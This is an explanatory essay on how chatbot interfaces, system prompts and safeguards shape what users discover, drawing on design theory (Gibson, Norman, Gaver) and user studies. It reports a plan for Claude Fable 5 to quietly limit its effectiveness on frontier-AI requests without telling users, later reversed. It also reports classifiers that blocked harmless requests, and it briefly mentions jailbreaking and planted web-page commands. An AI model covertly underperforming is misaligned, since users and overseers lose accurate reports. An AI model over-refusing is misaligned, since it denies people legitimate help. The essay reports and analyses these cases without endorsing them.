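# How chat interfaces shape what users discover, believe and misuse in AI systems

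## What a chat system consists of and what its users see

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI, run on large language models, which have learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and produce new text in response to the text they receive. A first-time user sees a box to type in, a send button and perhaps a few suggested questions. The screen has no full list of what the system can do, what it does badly or what it will decline to do. People learn these things from the replies they get, from other people and by guessing, sometimes wrongly.

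Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how design helps or hinders them, worked on the same difficulty with video recorders and office software decades before ChatGPT and its rivals. The difficulty matters more with chatbots, because users may stumble on dangerous capabilities that the maker has tried to keep out of reach.

A *capability* is something a deployed AI system can do when a user asks in a suitable way, whether or not anyone knows it can. The *model* is the language model on its own, and a *deployment* is the model together with the interface, tools, instructions and filters through which people use it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that the system users interact with "includes more than the model itself". Its other layers include memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring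 and policy enforcement.

### The path of one message

When someone asks ChatGPT whether it will rain in Leeds on Saturday, the application places the question in a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes this format. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages come from other programs. When instructions conflict, the model should follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation take priority over all of these. Text from a web page has no authority by default, so the model should ignore a command that somebody has planted there.

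The standing instructions at the top of the list are called the *system prompt*, whether the model's maker or another company wrote them. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and public collections, some of which include prompts that enthusiasts had extracted from closed products. The prompts covered the system's role, abilities, writing style, safety rules, available tools, values and answer quality. Nine prompts that Anthropic had published averaged 11,714 characters, so a one-line question can reach the model after several pages of instructions. Much of that text deals with mundane matters. For example, Lawfare quotes a line from the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt about users who do not want bullet points.

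Many deployments also check the message before the model answers it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classification models in the Azure OpenAI service examine both the user's prompt and the model's reply for certain categories of harmful content. A question about rain passes this check, and the model begins to generate text. Some OpenAI models first produce a *chain of thought*, which is working that the user sees at most in summary. OpenAI says it hides the working because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules for answers, and because competitors could profit from it.

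The model's training ended before Saturday's forecast existed, so it needs a tool, a separate program it can call. A system or developer message has already listed the available tools and the syntax for each. The model writes a message addressed to the browser tool, the application runs the search and adds the result to the list of messages, and the model runs again on the longer list. This loop repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. A forecast search only retrieves information, but other tools send emails or delete files. The finished reply passes through the output filter, if there is one, and appears on the screen.

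OpenAI states that users typically see only part of this sequence, namely their own messages, the replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools. They may not know that system or developer messages exist. They also may not know that ChatGPT drops part of the history in a very long conversation, so the model no longer receives some text that the user can still scroll up and read.

Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people what they knew about system prompts. About 43 percent knew of them, 45 percent suspected that something like them existed, and 12 percent had no idea. The respondents were keen users, 44 percent of whom used AI at least daily, so the general public probably knows less. Even people who know that system prompts exist often don't know what they contain, because most providers keep them confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them. Providers do this partly to protect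 their methods and partly to stop users from studying the safety rules and working around them. In the survey, 89 percent wanted at least some disclosure.

### Safeguards, seen and unseen

A *safeguard* is any training, filter or product rule meant to stop a system from giving harmful output. *Jailbreaking* means trying to make the system produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The most familiar sign of a safeguard is a *refusal*, a reply in which the system declines all or part of a request. A safeguard may also show itself in other ways, or the user may see no sign of it.

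Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in mid-2026, shows how many parts a chat system can have. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Anthropic built it on Claude Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company had decided in April not to release it to the general public. Fable 5 had the same underlying hacking ability, but with added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the main ones as classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or harmful output. When a classifier is triggered, the system sends the request to a less capable model. At launch, the system notified users of this switch for three classes of request, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* lists as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training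 another on its output). According to Anthropic's help pages, if users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Such filters also catch harmless requests. The reviewer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a reply from the weaker model. The classifiers in the later Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic knowingly accepted these errors because it wanted a wider margin of safety in cybersecurity.

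A fourth class of safeguard was at first invisible to users. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. According to the card, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, and this "will not be visible to the user". A user who got a poor answer would have had good reason to think the model was bad at the task. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. The original plan was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own principles. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants for its models, allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining but requires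 it to be open about the fact that it is not helping.

Visible notices did not always make clear which model was answering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which describes several organisations' failed attempts at a full evaluation, reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were measuring the strong model or its substitute. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. An ordinary user comparing notes with a friend, without the specialists' logs and test suites, has little chance of telling the two models apart.

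### One model in two products

The name Fable 5 covered two models. More often, one model is used in several products. Companies that build products on someone else's model (Anthropic calls them *operators*) can put the same model behind similar-looking text boxes and get different behaviour from each.

If a travel company gives the model a browser and an instruction to help with plans of any kind, customers who ask the Leeds question get a forecast. A train operator might give the same model a timetable and an instruction to discuss only trains, in which case it apologises and doesn't answer. Neither company's customers can tell from the screen which part of the deployment produced the response, and the train operator's may well decide that "the AI" cannot look up the weather. Neumann and colleagues warn of this mistake, in which users attribute to the model what comes from an instruction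 they have never read.

Changing the system prompt can also change a product overnight. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update to the system prompt in January 2026 made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's prompt after Grok had produced hate speech that the company blamed on unauthorised changes to the prompt. Public records of the edits, which Neumann and colleagues reproduce, show that on 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and on 12 July it added a similar one.

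Still, models don't follow instructions as reliably as computers execute code. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. In role-play, a longer character description made them disclose it less often, even though the description contained no instruction about disclosure. An explicit instruction to disclose helped only moderately, and with adversarial prompts the disclosure rate stayed below 25 percent and was often zero. A company that writes a rule into its system prompt therefore has to test whether the rule works in that product with that model.

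### Why nobody can list the capabilities in advance

A language model acquires its abilities in training, so its maker can't list everything it does the way the maker of a calculator can, where engineers put in each function on purpose. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for appliance installation instructions worded for a five-year-old. No engineer wrote this function in advance; the user creates it by asking.

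Developers cannot check every possible request. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^10, or 10^30, sequences of ten words. If only one in a trillion made a sensible request, 10^18 would remain, and a laboratory testing a million of them every second would need more than 30,000 years. Developers can test samples, and many requests resemble one another, but success on one request does not guarantee success on a similar one. Because the output is partly random, the system may even fail on a request it has already handled correctly.

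OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every behaviour, and that real use of its products includes many rare situations that appear only at scale. Models may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new setting. Developers search for particular abilities that worry them, and such a search led Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but these tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to look for. Users are left to discover the rest, which grows with every new tool or instruction.

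### Intended, unintended and unsafe capabilities

*Intended* capabilities are those the maker planned for and advertises. *Unintended but harmless* capabilities are those the maker did not plan for but no one objects to. *Unsafe* capabilities let a user do serious harm. The maker may know about an unsafe capability and guard against its use, or may not know that it exists.

One capability can be all of these at once, depending on who uses it. Suppose a chatbot can pick up a person's writing style from a few emails. An office manager uses it as the product page suggests, to draft replies that sound like her. Her son pastes in messages from his football coach and gets a farewell speech in the coach's voice, a use no product page mentions. A fraudster pastes in the manager's emails and gets a payment request that her bookkeeper will believe she wrote. In each case, the model reads samples and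 writes new text to match.

This makes misuse hard to prevent. A filter can examine the words of a request, but as OpenAI notes, the assistant rarely has access to the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. The manager and the fraudster might type the same sentence, so blocking it would deny the manager an advertised feature, while allowing it would help the fraudster. Even when a safeguard works, the capability remains in the system, and a successful jailbreak makes it available again.

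### Menus, text boxes and Norman's two gulfs

A new user of a word processor can find out what it does by reading its menus, which list commands such as inserting a table, counting words and printing. Unavailable commands appear in grey. If something is not in the menus, the program most likely cannot do it. A text box accepts requests for a table, a sonnet, a diagnosis or a train ticket, and it looks the same whichever one the user is about to type. Designers would say that it offers many affordances (actions open to the user) but few signifiers (perceivable signs of those actions).

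In 1986 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman named two gaps between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* is the distance between what someone wants to do and the actions the machine allows. The *gulf of evaluation* is the effort of finding out what state the machine is in and whether it has done what the person wanted. Norman gave the example of a film projector at a conference in Italy. The speaker could not work out how to thread the film, and several members of the audience came up to help, but fourteen minutes passed before a technician got the projector running. The speaker and the helpers did not know which steps to take, and even with the film in place they could not easily tell whether it was in correctly.

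Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the first gulf, since a user states the goal in plain words and has no sequence of commands to learn, while the second may widen because the output varies and takes effort to check. The claim about evaluation is the stronger of the two. After a sort command, a glance at the column settles whether the program has sorted it. A chatbot's summary of a lease reads just as smoothly when it leaves out the clause about the deposit, and only someone who reads the lease will notice. The gulf of execution narrows for a person who already has a suitable request in mind. For anyone else the old question, how do I do this, gives way to an earlier one, whether this is something the system does at all. (Subramonyam and colleagues have a name for the wider difficulty of planning a request, the *gulf of envisioning*.)

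People type something, look at the output and draw conclusions about a system they mostly cannot see. Which capabilities do they find that way, and do they find the dangerous ones by accident or only by looking for them? What do they wrongly assume about the rest? Companies also show users *safety cues*, which are anything meant to make people more careful, such as a warning, a disclaimer or a request to approve an action. Which of these cues change what people do?

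## Affordances and signifiers

### What the two words mean

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun *affordance* from the verb *to afford*. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), a chapter of a book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting. Knee height varies, so a bench can afford sitting to a mother but not to her toddler, and measuring the bench alone is not enough to identify the affordance. Affordances include dangers. The brink of a cliff affords falling off, and a knife affords both cutting and being cut.

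Gibson held that a postbox affords posting to anyone who can write letters in a place with a postal service, including people with nothing to send today. Earlier psychologists had held that it invites a letter only when a person has one to post. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, reduce Gibson's position to three properties. An affordance exists relative to what a particular actor can do, does not depend on whether the actor perceives it, and does not change as the actor's needs change. By this standard, a chatbot that can rescale a recipe from four people to thirty affords this to a school cook who has never thought of asking.

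Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), but he changed its meaning. In the passage that McGrenere and Ho quote, affordance refers to "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", and in an endnote he adds that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of what they see, based on past experience. McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has no handle or push plate. For Gibson, the door affords opening to anyone able to open it. In Norman's 1988 usage, it affords opening only if something about it indicates how it opens and the person has learned to interpret that cue.

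Designers then used "affordance" in both senses and in others. Of nineteen research papers that McGrenere and Ho reviewed, eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman's 1988 usage and five followed neither. One of those five used the word to mean a virtual joystick. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) took some of the blame, explaining that his 1988 book had been about *perceived* affordances. Designers had provoked the essay by saying that they had "put an affordance" on a screen when they had drawn an icon. A user can click anywhere on a screen with or without the icon, which only shows where a click will do something useful.

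Norman (2008), in *Signifiers, not affordances*, gave that job its own word and told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, kept both terms. An affordance is again a relationship between an object and an agent, so a chair does not afford lifting to a person too frail to lift it. A signifier is "any perceivable indicator that communicates appropriate behavior", whether deliberate, like the word "push" on a door, or accidental, like a trail across snow. Norman once could not empty a sink in a London hotel. He tried to prise up the stopper with a spoon and finally went to the front desk, where he learned that he had to push it down. The sink afforded draining but had no signifier for it, so its *discoverability*, the ease with which a user can find out which actions are possible, was close to nil.

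Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) argue that Gibson's concept concerns animals in their surroundings and has limited relevance to software design. This is a good objection to one part of the theory. Gibson thought that light reaching the eye usually carries enough information for an animal to see what a surface affords without much learning, but the light from a text box carries no information about whether the model behind it can read Portuguese. The concept is still useful without this theory of vision, because it separates whether a chatbot can do something for a particular user from whether the user has any way of telling.

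### Four cases

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) classifies affordances in a grid, by whether an action is possible and whether the available information suggests that it is. This information can be missing, as when brush hides a pit that someone could fall into. It can also mislead, as when a handle suggests that a locked door can be pulled open. The examples below apply the grid to chatbots.

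| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Something the user perceives indicates it** | *Perceptible affordance:* an upload button sits beside the text box, and the chatbot reads the lease that a user attaches. | *False affordance:* the chatbot offers to send a reminder on Friday, but this deployment cannot start a conversation. |
| **Nothing the user perceives indicates it** | *Hidden affordance:* the chatbot can rework a knitting pattern for a larger size, but nothing on the screen mentions knitting. | *Correct rejection:* the chatbot cannot unlock the user's front door, nothing suggests that it can, and the user does not try. |

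The term "false affordance" is still used, but McGrenere and Ho rightly object that the information is false and there is no affordance. Gibson called this *misinformation* and gave the example of an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it.

Gaver treats hidden affordances as a source of mistakes that better design can remove. This view suits the knitting pattern better than it suits an ability such as finding where someone took a photo, which can help a stalker as readily as a traveller. Norman remarked in passing in 1999 that it is sometimes best to hide a real affordance, and the maker of a chatbot may well decide the same about a dangerous capability.

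Correct rejection is less reliable with chatbots than with doors. Gaver assumed that people usually will not think of an impossible action if nothing suggests it. Chatbot users do, because they arrive with ideas from films, news stories and friends. Suppose a retired teacher believes that a chatbot learns immediately from every correction and passes it on to other users. She might spend an evening correcting its account of her village's history, even though nothing on the screen suggested that this would work.

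In *Imagined Affordance* (2015), Peter Nagy and Gina Neff argue that some affordances are *imagined*: they arise from users' perceptions, attitudes and expectations together with what the technology does and what its designers intended. The expectations need not be fully conscious or rational. Gaver had deliberately left culture and experience out of his definition of affordance because he thought they only draw attention to some affordances over others. Nagy and Neff's concept explains the teacher's evening better than Gaver's grid does, but if her expectation helps to make the affordance, it becomes harder to say that she was mistaken. It is clearer to treat what she imagined as part of her *mental model*, her working belief about what the system does, and to compare that belief with what the system can do.

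### How strongly a design pushes

A product can make a possible action easy, tedious or compulsory, and Gaver's grid does not distinguish these cases. An early post at The Society Pages proposed four verbs for such differences, after a student asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. Both keep people off the land, but the rope is closer to a polite request. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) extended the list to six *mechanisms*: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. They did so partly in response to what they call a false binary, in which an object either affords something or does not. Each verb is a metaphor for how a design changes the effort or the possibility of an action. Davis, in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, accordingly defines affordances as the way a technology's features shape, without determining,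 its functions and effects.

The same feature can work differently for different people, so the framework adds three conditions. In CaMP Anthropology's interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (2021), Davis describes perception as what someone knows about a technology's functions, and dexterity as their skill and capacity to operate it. Cultural and institutional legitimacy is how much social support they have in using it. A chatbot's upload button doesn't help an office worker who does not recognise the paperclip icon (perception), a colleague whose screen reader skips the icon (dexterity), or another whose employer forbids staff to upload clients' files (legitimacy).

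Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, applied the framework to ChatGPT's features for rating its answers. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 users recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They combined the survey responses with their own analysis of the interface.

| Mechanism | Effect of the design on an action | Cooper and Zafiroglu's finding for ChatGPT's feedback features |
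|---|---|---|
| Request | Recommends it, but the user can skip it | Checkboxes steered comments towards whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless |
| Demand | Makes it a condition of going further | Users had to prompt ChatGPT before they could give feedback |
| Encourage | Makes it easy or attractive | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons after regenerating an answer, and comments on performance |
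| Discourage | Makes it harder but still possible | Feedback from groups, and discussion among users |
| Refuse | Makes it impossible | Changing feedback after submitting it |
| Allow | Leaves it open without pushing either way | Discussing ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on social media |

Seventy-six percent of respondents had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, 63 percent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 percent had written a comment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report risks and harmful outputs. Yet among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common motive was contributing to AI development, and social or ethical concern was the least common of the motives listed. Another 78 respondents did not report using any of the three features. Their most common reason, given by 35 percent, was that they did not know the option existed. The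 icons were on the screen, so users can miss a signifier even when it is visible.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design narrows what users contribute. Some rows of the table can be confirmed without a survey, since anyone who used the product could see that it offered no way to revise a rating. The claim that the design *encouraged* comments about performance is weaker. The study did not compare a second interface, so its respondents may simply have cared more about performance than about ethics. The respondents were also early adopters reporting their own behaviour, and Cooper and Zafiroglu say that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general.

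Recent design work keeps the basic form and adds to it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends thumbs as the main way to start giving feedback, with a bold label such as "Share feedback" above them. Such a label might have helped some of the people who missed the option in 2023 to notice it. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which covers feedback that users give the chatbot during a conversation, presents a prototype that ties comments to particular passages and asks the user follow-up questions.

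### Hard cases for the definitions

Under Gibson's definition an affordance either exists or doesn't, which poorly describes a chatbot that produces a valid crossword grid one time in ten. McGrenere and Ho argue that this division is too crude even for stairs. They cite the psychologist William Warren, who divided the height of a step by the length of the climber's leg. Climbing takes the least energy at one value of this ratio, and above a higher value nobody can climb the stairs on two legs. Between those values, people can climb the stairs with varying difficulty. McGrenere and Ho therefore rate an affordance on two scales, the ease of the action and the clarity of the information about it.

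The crossword example needs a further scale, for reliability, because asking for a crossword is easy but the result is unreliable. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65 percent after ten attempts and just over 90 percent after 22. That is good enough for a puzzle-setter, who can check a grid in a few minutes. A dog owner who asks about a safe dose of a medicine, and gets the right answer one time in ten, cannot tell it from the nine wrong ones. At the same success rate, the chatbot affords the puzzle-setter something useful and the dog owner nothing, so an account of what the system affords should include the user's ability to check. This also applies to harmful requests, since a person who can test the results may not need a reliable system.

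Gibson supposed that the environment may offer many things that no animal has yet taken up, so an ability that nobody has tried can still be an affordance. On Norman's 1988 usage it would not count as one, since nobody perceives it. Gibson's view fits chatbots better, because otherwise an ability would come into being only when someone discovered it. But his view is also harder to apply, because a claim about a chatbot's untried ability is usually a guess until someone tries it, whereas an engineer can measure an untested chair and predict whether it will hold a person of a given weight. Affordances also depend on who could make the request. If a request works only in the vocabulary of an organic chemist, the system affords the action to chemists, and if it works only as a string of characters that no human would compose, the system has the capability but affords it to practically nobody.

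A system may have an ability but decline to use it. Claude Fable 5 had the hacking ability of Claude Mythos behind a set of classifiers, and whether the deployment afforded its use depended on the user. Norman describes a physical barrier that also worked differently for different people, a row of vertical pipes across a service road in a park. The pipes appeared to block cars, but they were made of rubber, so park vehicles could drive through them. They were designed to mislead ordinary drivers and let through those who knew about the rubber. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, a safeguard that withstands every rewording *refuses* the action, while one that gives way at the third attempt only *discourages* it. The chatbot may apologise in the same words in both cases, so users may not be able to tell from the reply alone which kind of safeguard they have met.

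### Does a chat box have signifiers?

McGrenere and Ho noted that command-line interfaces, in which a user types commands at a prompt, often give little or no information about the available options. A chat box looks much like a command line, and this suggests an argument that it has no signifiers at all:

1. A signifier is a perceivable sign that tells a user which action is possible and how to do it.
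2. The actions that matter to a chatbot's user are things like summarising a lease or planning a journey.
3. Before the first message, the user perceives only an empty box and a send button.
4. The box and the button look the same whether or not the system can summarise a lease.
5. A sign that looks the same whether or not an action is possible cannot tell anyone that it is possible.
6. Therefore a chat box has no signifiers for the actions that matter to its user.

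The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than "no signifiers at all", because an empty box signifies typing. McGrenere and Ho would call typing a nested affordance, as pressing a key is nested within playing the piano. The box shows users that they can type but not how well the system will respond, just as visible keys don't show whether a piano is in tune.

The third premise is the weakest, because many products put more on the screen. The smallest addition is placeholder text, the grey words inside an empty box. "Ask anything" shows newcomers that they can ask ordinary questions, which a command line never did. But it would look the same above a model that could not do arithmetic, so premise 5 still applies. Taken literally, it is also false of every chatbot that declines some requests. "Ask about train times" is better because it names an action and hints at the product's limits.

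Suggested prompts are signifiers by any definition. A button marked "Summarise a document" names an action and lets the user start it. Suggested prompts therefore refute the argument for the actions they name. But they cover very few actions, and because the maker usually chooses them, they tend to show the uses the maker intended. Adding hundreds more would not solve the problem because, as McGrenere and Ho point out, visual aids for novices become clutter for experts.

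Norman argued in 1999 that people know how to use a screen largely through learned conventions, whereas the physical form of a door handle shows them how to use it. Anyone who has sent a text message recognises the speech bubbles in a chat interface and knows to type, send, wait for an answer and reply to it. But this convention comes from conversations between people, so it creates expectations that the software may not meet. For example, a friend can usually keep a promise to write on Friday and remembers how a long conversation began. ChatGPT may be unable to send that message, and it may have dropped the start of the conversation.

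Users get the fullest signs of what a chatbot can do after they send the first message. Gaver introduced the term *sequential affordances* for cases in which one action reveals the next. For example, a person who grasps a door handle and presses down discovers that it turns. A chatbot that ends its summary by offering to draft a letter to the landlord seems to do the same. However, the handle's movement comes from the mechanism that opens the door, whereas the chatbot's offer is generated text, which the model can produce even if the deployment lacks what it needs to carry it out. A summary that the user has checked is therefore good evidence that the system can summarise, but the offer to draft a letter is weaker evidence that it can draft one.

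Users also learn from other people's posts outside the chat box. Norman called such traces *social signifiers*. At a university in Korea, the flat top of a wall beside a stairwell happened to be able to hold empty drink containers, and once one person had left a container there, others could see that they could do the same. A screenshot of a clever chatbot answer can similarly reveal abilities that no suggested prompt mentions, including ones the maker never planned or would prefer not to publicize. But it may show the one success in ten attempts, or an answer from a deployment whose system prompt has since changed.

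An empty chat box signifies that the user can type a request, but not which requests the system can carry out, which it will handle badly and which it will decline. Designers can add signifiers for particular actions, such as suggested prompts, and users can find others, of varying reliability, in the system's replies and other people's posts. These signifiers are still incomplete, so users can infer almost nothing from the absence of a suggested prompt, whereas a command's absence from a word processor's menus suggests that the program doesn't offer it.

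## How people find out what a chatbot can do

A chatbot gives few signs of what it can do, so people mostly learn by asking it for things and seeing what comes back. How much they learn this way depends on the system's discoverability, which is easy to confuse with its capability and its usability. Usability is how quickly and comfortably a person can get something done once they know the system can do it. A system can be both capable and usable while most of its uses remain undiscovered.

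Pyae (2026), in *From Prompts to Worlds*, watched 24 people run into problems of discoverability, usability and capability with Marble, a commercial tool that turns a written description into a walkable three-dimensional scene. One participant knew at once what to ask for but could not find the text box, although a short tutorial had just covered entering a prompt. Others knew what they wanted to change but could not find the button for it. These were discoverability problems, and moving the controls would have helped the person looking for the text box. Each scene also took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, a usability problem that left one participant sleepy. When somebody asked for a single table and three people sitting on a sofa, the scene did not reliably contain them. This was a limit of the tool's capability, which only a better model would have fixed.

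Few people can miss the text box in ChatGPT. What they have to find is a request worth typing into it.

### The gulf of envisioning

Norman's gulf of execution begins once a person has formed an intention. Designers could mostly take that intention for granted, because someone who clicks the Bold button already wants bold text. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that with a language model, forming the intention is itself difficult. Their gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial idea and a prompt that makes good use of the model's abilities. To cross it, users must imagine what they could ask, how to ask it and what a good answer would look like.

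Subramonyam and colleagues use the term *capability gap* for the difficulty of working out what to ask a model for. In one of their examples, someone who needs a retirement speech types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets a toast that would suit any Taylor. A better request would explain that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, set a length of about five minutes, and ask for some humour and good wishes for the golf course. To write that request, the user has to have planned part of the speech already. The term is awkward because the user lacks a plan, while the model may be capable of writing the speech.

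The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of putting the plan into words. A friend would hear "make it punchy" and "keep it snappy" as much the same request, but a model can produce quite different output after a small change of wording. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting research, still describes prompting as a skill that can challenge experienced users. Nielsen (2025), in *Prompt Augmentation*, calls the problem an articulation barrier and notes that even highly literate people can struggle to put their needs in writing.

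The *intentionality gap* appears when a user reads the model's response. Someone who asks for a toast without having thought about what it should contain has nothing to compare the result with, and cannot easily judge whether the model could do better.

Being able to make any number of attempts in a chat helps users, but it doesn't remove the need to envision a result in advance. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people tend to fixate on the first version they see and tinker with it, so a user may spend ten messages polishing a speech built on the wrong idea. Their argument is based on cognitive research and an inspection of existing products, and they did not test it on users. Chat logs give some idea of how much people try out in practice.

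### Early habits in 140,000 chat sessions

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) covers 139,535 sessions that 7,955 users had with a free chatbot on the website Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024. The users had agreed to have their chats collected. The chatbot offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, from October 2023, also GPT-4. Many of the analyses include only the 2,032 most persistent users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days.

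The researchers took the first message of each session and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", the task is writing the program, and the wording is a plain instruction with "please". They used an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers, to measure how far apart two messages were. They counted a wording as a new type if it was more than a set distance from every type that person had used before, and did the same for tasks.

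The average user kept trying new types of task at a steady rate, but tried new types of wording less and less often. After *i* sessions, that user had tried about 0.645*i* + 0.9 types of task and about ln(*i* + 0.77) + 0.45 types of wording.

| Sessions so far | Types of task | Types of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

People kept bringing new tasks but phrased their requests in the same few ways. Each person's successive messages also became more alike over time, a trend that nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled that person's sessions into random order. Different users' wordings did not become more alike, as they should have if practice were teaching everyone the best way to phrase a request.

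Zhu and colleagues then tracked 13 common words and phrases across users' sessions. Users who wrote one of them in their first five sessions used it later at 5.7 to 49.4 times the rate of users who had not. For example, users who wrote "please" early on used it in 29 percent of their later sessions, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. The ratio was only a little over two for the letter "b" and the comma, which the researchers included as a comparison.

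This pattern could reflect habit formation, but it could also reflect existing traits, since a polite person will write "please" in the first session and the fiftieth without forming a new habit. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression that gave each user a separate baseline, and the link with early use remained strong. But whether someone wrote "please" in the first five sessions is also a fixed fact about that person, so the regression cannot cleanly separate a habit formed in those sessions from one the person already had. The same doubt applies to the finding that people whose early wordings varied more kept using the service for longer, since curiosity could explain both. The researchers accept that their data support no causal conclusion.

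People seem to start exploring again when they switch to a new model. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the last few GPT-3.5 sessions were very similar to one another, but the first GPT-4 sessions differed from them about as much as a newcomer's early sessions differ from one another. These users had chosen to try GPT-4, however, and may already have been inclined to experiment. An unannounced update would give users no reason to start exploring again.

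Zhu and colleagues describe their overall result as an *agency paradox*, in which an interface that lets people type anything may leave them less motivated to explore. They attribute this to chatbots giving a passable answer to almost any request, so users get no sign that a different request would have produced a better one. A command line returns an error when it can't interpret a command, but someone who receives a mediocre summary from a chatbot may conclude that the AI can do no better.

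The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare the chat box with a more restrictive interface, so it cannot show that the freedom discourages exploring. The logs also don't record whether users were happy with the answers, so some may have stopped varying their wording because it already worked.

Users' phrasing settled, but the steady growth in tasks suggests that they kept finding new uses, which is better news for discoverability than the word "paradox" implies. The more recent *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested them under European data-protection law and donated them. An index of the variety of topics per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. However, every donor had held at least 100 conversations, so the sample leaves out anyone who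 tried ChatGPT, found little use for it and gave up.

Zhu and colleagues' sample comes from one free service with two models that are now far out of date. The researchers told users apart by internet address, so a family sharing a connection could count as one person. And because they read only opening messages, they would have missed anything a user discovered later in a conversation.

### Medical advice with and without a user

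People may get much less from a chatbot than it could provide, even when they use it for an obvious purpose. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

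Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

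When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and picked the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did about as well as the control group at picking a course of action but worse at naming a condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times higher.

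The transcripts show roughly where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one at some point while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models gave the correct answer in about 95 of 100 cases, but in 69 of 100 when a person described the case to them. Fewer than 35 of 100 of the participants' final answers were correct, so more correct answers were lost after a model had given them than before.

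Part of the early loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

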